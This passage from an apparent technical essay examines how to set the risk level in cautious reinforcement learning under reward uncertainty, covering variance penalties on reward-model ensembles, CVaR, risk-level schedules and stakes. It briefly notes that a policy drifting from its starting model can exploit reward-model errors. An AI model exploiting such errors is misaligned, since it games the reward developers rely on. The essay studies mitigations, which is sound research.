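at each step, provided that its beliefs about different states are independent. For 95% confidence in a world with 16 states, this is the 0.32nd percentile. The agent would need more than 300 samples before it could expect even one to fall below that point. The result is only a lower bound, and it can be very pessimistic, because it requires the calculation to hold at every state at once.

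### Borrowing the level from the KL penalty

Developers of language models already have one setting that limits optimization: the weight β on the KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues also use it as the temperature of the soft minimum, which fixes the coefficient of the variance penalty at

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}$$

and leaves nothing further to tune.

The proposal handles changes in reward scale well. If a developer doubles both the rewards and β, the penalty also doubles and the trained model stays the same, whereas a fixed coefficient would become twice as strict. It also makes sense for the coefficient to rise as β falls, because a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point, where it can exploit more of the reward models' errors.

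The size of the penalty is the problem. With average score $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, ideal training multiplies a response's starting probability by a factor proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\frac{\mu}{\beta}-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\Big)$$

As β falls, the influence of the variance grows faster than that of the average score. If one response scores one point higher on average than another but has a variance 0.1 higher, the trained model favors it only when β is above 0.05. A developer may lower β to let the model improve further, but past some point the model will favor responses that the reward models agree on, even if those responses are mediocre.

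For reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues reported a variance coefficient of 0.1 and a KL weight β of 0.01. With that β, the formula gives a coefficient of 50, which is 500 times as large. If two responses have the same average score but one has a variance 0.01 higher, ideal training with a coefficient of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the more uncertain response by 0.90. With a coefficient of 50, it multiplies them by about $10^{-22}$. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable coefficients worked well, but that finding is unlikely to cover a difference this large. They used a coefficient of 0.5 for best-of-$n$ sampling, where the formula does not directly apply because the method has no β.

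Hahami and colleagues tie the two coefficients together for simplicity, but they write that the coefficients "play distinct roles and need not coincide" and that a developer could use a temperature of $c\beta$ with some other factor $c$. The coefficient β expresses how much the developer trusts the starting model, and the temperature expresses how much the developer distrusts the reward models. When the two are tied, someone who raises β to preserve a model's writing style also unintentionally weakens its protection against errors in the reward. Choosing $c$ freely solves this, but the developer must then choose a risk level again.

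Prescribing the coefficient also removes a useful correction. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tunable coefficient may have been compensating for inaccurate variances, and that a prescribed one requires accurate variances. Variances estimated from five reward models are usually inaccurate. I would keep β in the formula as a unit of measurement, so that rescaling the rewards does no harm, and tune $c$. The settings of Coste and colleagues correspond to $c = 500$.

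### How published studies chose

Coste and colleagues set the coefficient for best-of-$n$ sampling to 0.5 because that value performed best. For their main comparison in reinforcement learning, they also picked the KL weight that gave each method its best final performance. In both cases, they measured performance with the large reward model that stood in for the true reward. This is a fair way to find out what each method can achieve, but a developer who could consult the true reward would not need an ensemble.

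The same question arises for Javed and colleagues, who report λ = 0.8 for TrashBot, 0.15 for Reacher and 0.3 for Boxing. They describe the TrashBot and Boxing values as the best, and measured performance by trash collected and game score, which the agent could not see. In TrashBot, the agent would give up a point of mean return only if it gained at least 4 points of CVaR, while in Boxing it required only 0.43. A developer who tuned λ on one of these two games and reused it in the other would have started far from the reported value.

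Suppose the developer tunes λ in simulation by drawing a "true" reward function from the posterior many times and comparing the average true returns. Apart from training errors, λ = 1 must score highest, because it maximizes exactly that average. To justify a lower λ, the developer needs either a measure that gives extra weight to bad cases or evidence that the posterior is wrong, and neither can be derived from the posterior itself.

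Of the three settings, the one for Reacher is the easiest to defend without knowing the true reward function. Under the posterior, reaching the target was certain to be good, and a designer could have seen from the candidate reward functions alone that the arm could avoid the region and still spend its time at the target, so setting λ low risked little.

For TrashBot, much of the gain probably came from easier training. If so, the policy trained with λ = 0.8 might also have had the higher mean return over the posterior, and a designer could legitimately have picked it by comparing the trained policies on that measure. Boxing is the hardest case because the agent's candidate reward functions disagreed about the danger of staying close to the opponent, and only the game score showed how much that danger mattered. A more convincing experiment would fix λ on one set of tasks and report results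 on another.

### Caution that fades as evidence arrives

A fixed risk level does not mean a fixed amount of caution. Suppose an agent has $n$ observations of how good an action is, each with a standard deviation of $s$, so that its posterior for the average is roughly normal with a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt n$. At α = 0.95, CVaR lies below the mean by about

$$2.06\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

With α fixed, quadrupling the number of observations halves the penalty. Wang and Zhou prove a version of this for CVaR applied at every step when the transition probabilities are unknown. On average, the cautious estimate of a policy's value falls below the true value by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the total number of observations, as long as every state keeps receiving a share of them.

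The benefit of caution also shrinks as observations accumulate. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Policy Gradient Optimzation for Bayesian-Risk MDPs with General Convex Losses*, planned routes across a simulated frozen lake with holes, again with unknown transition probabilities. After five observations, the average loss was 1.03 lower with CVaR at the 0.9 level than with the mean. After 50 observations, it was only 0.04 lower, and all the policies were close to the best possible one.

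Wang and Zhou also tested uncertain rewards. In each round, their agent saw a description of the situation, chose one of ten options and received a noisy reward. At α = 0.5 and 0.8, the cautious agent lost less reward overall than Thompson sampling. At α = 0.9, it had the smallest total loss after about 50,000 rounds but the largest after 200,000.

The reversal shows why caution may not fade by itself as it is supposed to. A very cautious agent avoids options it knows little about, so it gathers no data on them and its uncertainty stays large. The theory assumes a steady supply of observations, which the agent's own caution can cut off.

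This experiment is closer to the problem of an unknown objective than the frozen lake is, but the agent still received a true reward after every choice, which a robot that learned from demonstrations does not. For the robot in the yard, the relevant $N$ is the number of demonstrations, comparisons and answers that bear on the soil. With a fixed α, the robot therefore stays cautious about soil no matter how many deliveries it makes.

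### Schedules for the level itself

Song and colleagues also change the level as the agent learns. Early on, their agent evaluates actions at a low percentile of the posterior, which makes it cautious. Later it moves to high percentiles, which make it optimistic about whatever it has not tried. In planning round $k$, the percentile for an action is

$$q_k=\max\Big\{1-\delta\,\frac{n_k}{\bar n_k}\,\frac{\ln(2k)}{\sqrt k},\ q_{\min}\Big\}$$

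Here $n_k$ is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state, and $\bar n_k$ is the average over all states and actions. An untried action counts as tried once in both. The user chooses the floor $q_{\min}$ and the sensitivity δ. With δ = 1 and a floor of 0.2, the percentile for an action with an average number of visits stays near the floor for about 20 rounds, passes the median after about 120 and reaches the 76th after 1,000.

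They compared the schedule with fixed percentiles and with a form of Thompson sampling, over 100 runs each. One environment was a chain of states with a small reward at the start and a large one at the far end. In a six-state chain, an agent fixed at the 10th percentile stayed near the start and collected the small reward. In a ten-state chain, agents fixed at the 10th, 30th and even 50th percentiles all stayed near the start, while the agent with the schedule reached the far end.

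The other environment was a frozen lake with a shortcut that led into a hole 70% or 90% of the time. The schedule again lost less reward than Thompson sampling. Among the fixed levels, the 30th percentile generally did better than the less cautious 50th, but the 10th, the most cautious of the three, could do worse than the 30th.

All these tests used known rewards, and the schedule would be dangerous if the agent used it unchanged with an unknown reward function. It gives a higher percentile to actions the agent has rarely taken, so that the agent will try them and learn what happens. A robot in the yard would grow steadily more optimistic about the soil because it had never driven there, and would eventually cross it to learn whether driving on soil is bad, which crossing cannot reveal. A version for unknown reward functions would have to count people's answers instead of visits and use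 optimism to choose which questions to ask.

The schedule's early caution also depends on the choice of δ, not just on the schedule's shape. Song and colleagues mention $\delta=1/\sqrt{SA}$, with $A$ actions in each of $S$ states, for users who care mainly about learning efficiently. With 16 states and four actions, δ is 0.125, and the percentile used for an action with an average number of visits never falls below the 87th, so the early caution disappears for such actions.

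Other schedules start near risk-neutral and become more risk-averse. Montero and colleagues lowered the temperature of their soft minimum from 2 to 0.5 during training, and Wang, Liu and Blanchet enlarged their ambiguity set as the language model moved away from its starting point. These schedules follow the progress of training, while the evidence about the reward stays the same. A policy gains little from hedging when it can hardly do anything yet, but needs more protection once it has moved far from familiar responses.

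Montero and colleagues' experiments used known grading criteria, so they do not show how such a schedule would perform over candidate reward functions. Training with λ = 1 until the policy is competent, then lowering λ, would be a natural remedy for the instability that Javed and colleagues saw near λ = 0. An agent could also reduce its caution as people supply more evidence, since the amount of evidence is separate from training progress.

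### Matching the level to the stakes

Brown and colleagues want a self-driving car to be more cautious than a vacuuming robot, but CVaR does not produce this difference by itself. The mean and CVaR both scale with the returns, so an agent with fixed α and λ behaves the same way whether a point stands for a cent or a human life. To make the car more cautious, someone has to choose a different λ for each machine.

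The soft minimum does respond to stakes, because its temperature τ has the same units as the return. This sensitivity to scale seemed like a defect earlier, but it is useful when the return is measured in meaningful units. A company could set one temperature in dollars for all its robots, and those with larger possible losses would be more careful. If the scale is arbitrary, as it is for most learned reward functions, then the level of caution at a fixed temperature is arbitrary too.

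Wang and Zhou's frozen lake shows how the best level can vary with the stakes. They changed the probability that an agent would escape from a hole when it tried to, and compared four values of α:

| Probability of escape | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best α | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When holes are hard to leave, the agent does better by avoiding them even before it knows much about them. If they are easy to leave, falling in does little harm, and the agent learns from it that holes are harmless. But the agent did not know the escape probability, so it could not have chosen its own α from this table. The designer would need a rough idea of how reversible mistakes are, which is often easier to judge than the exact probabilities. Extra caution also took more computation. At an escape probability of 0.1, α = 0.99 was only slightly better than 0.9, but the agent needed 253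 seconds instead of 34. These results are for uncertain transitions with known rewards.

### Learning the level from people

People's actions partly reveal their tolerance for risk, so an agent might infer its risk level from the same demonstrations it uses to learn the reward function. Javed and colleagues mention several methods that assume the expert is risk-averse and train a policy to match that aversion. These methods deal with risk from chance in the environment, and Javed and colleagues see no clear way to adapt them to uncertainty about the reward function.

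It is hard to learn from human behavior how cautious an agent should be when it is uncertain about its reward function. A person who drives slowly past a playground shows how they weigh a small chance of an accident against a few lost seconds. But they know what they want and have never had to act while unsure of it, so their driving doesn't show how a machine should act under that uncertainty. Brown and colleagues also leave the demonstrator's attitude to risk aside because the robot can then be safer than the person who taught it.

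Better evidence would come from people who act for someone else. A new gardener who doesn't know whether the bare soil is a flower bed has the same problem as the robot. Whether the gardener walks across, goes around or knocks on the door to ask shows how willing they are to risk going against the owner's wishes. Demonstrations from assistants, carers or contractors in their first week could show how much caution people expect from someone who does not yet know their wishes, although these workers' caution would also reflect a fear of being fired.
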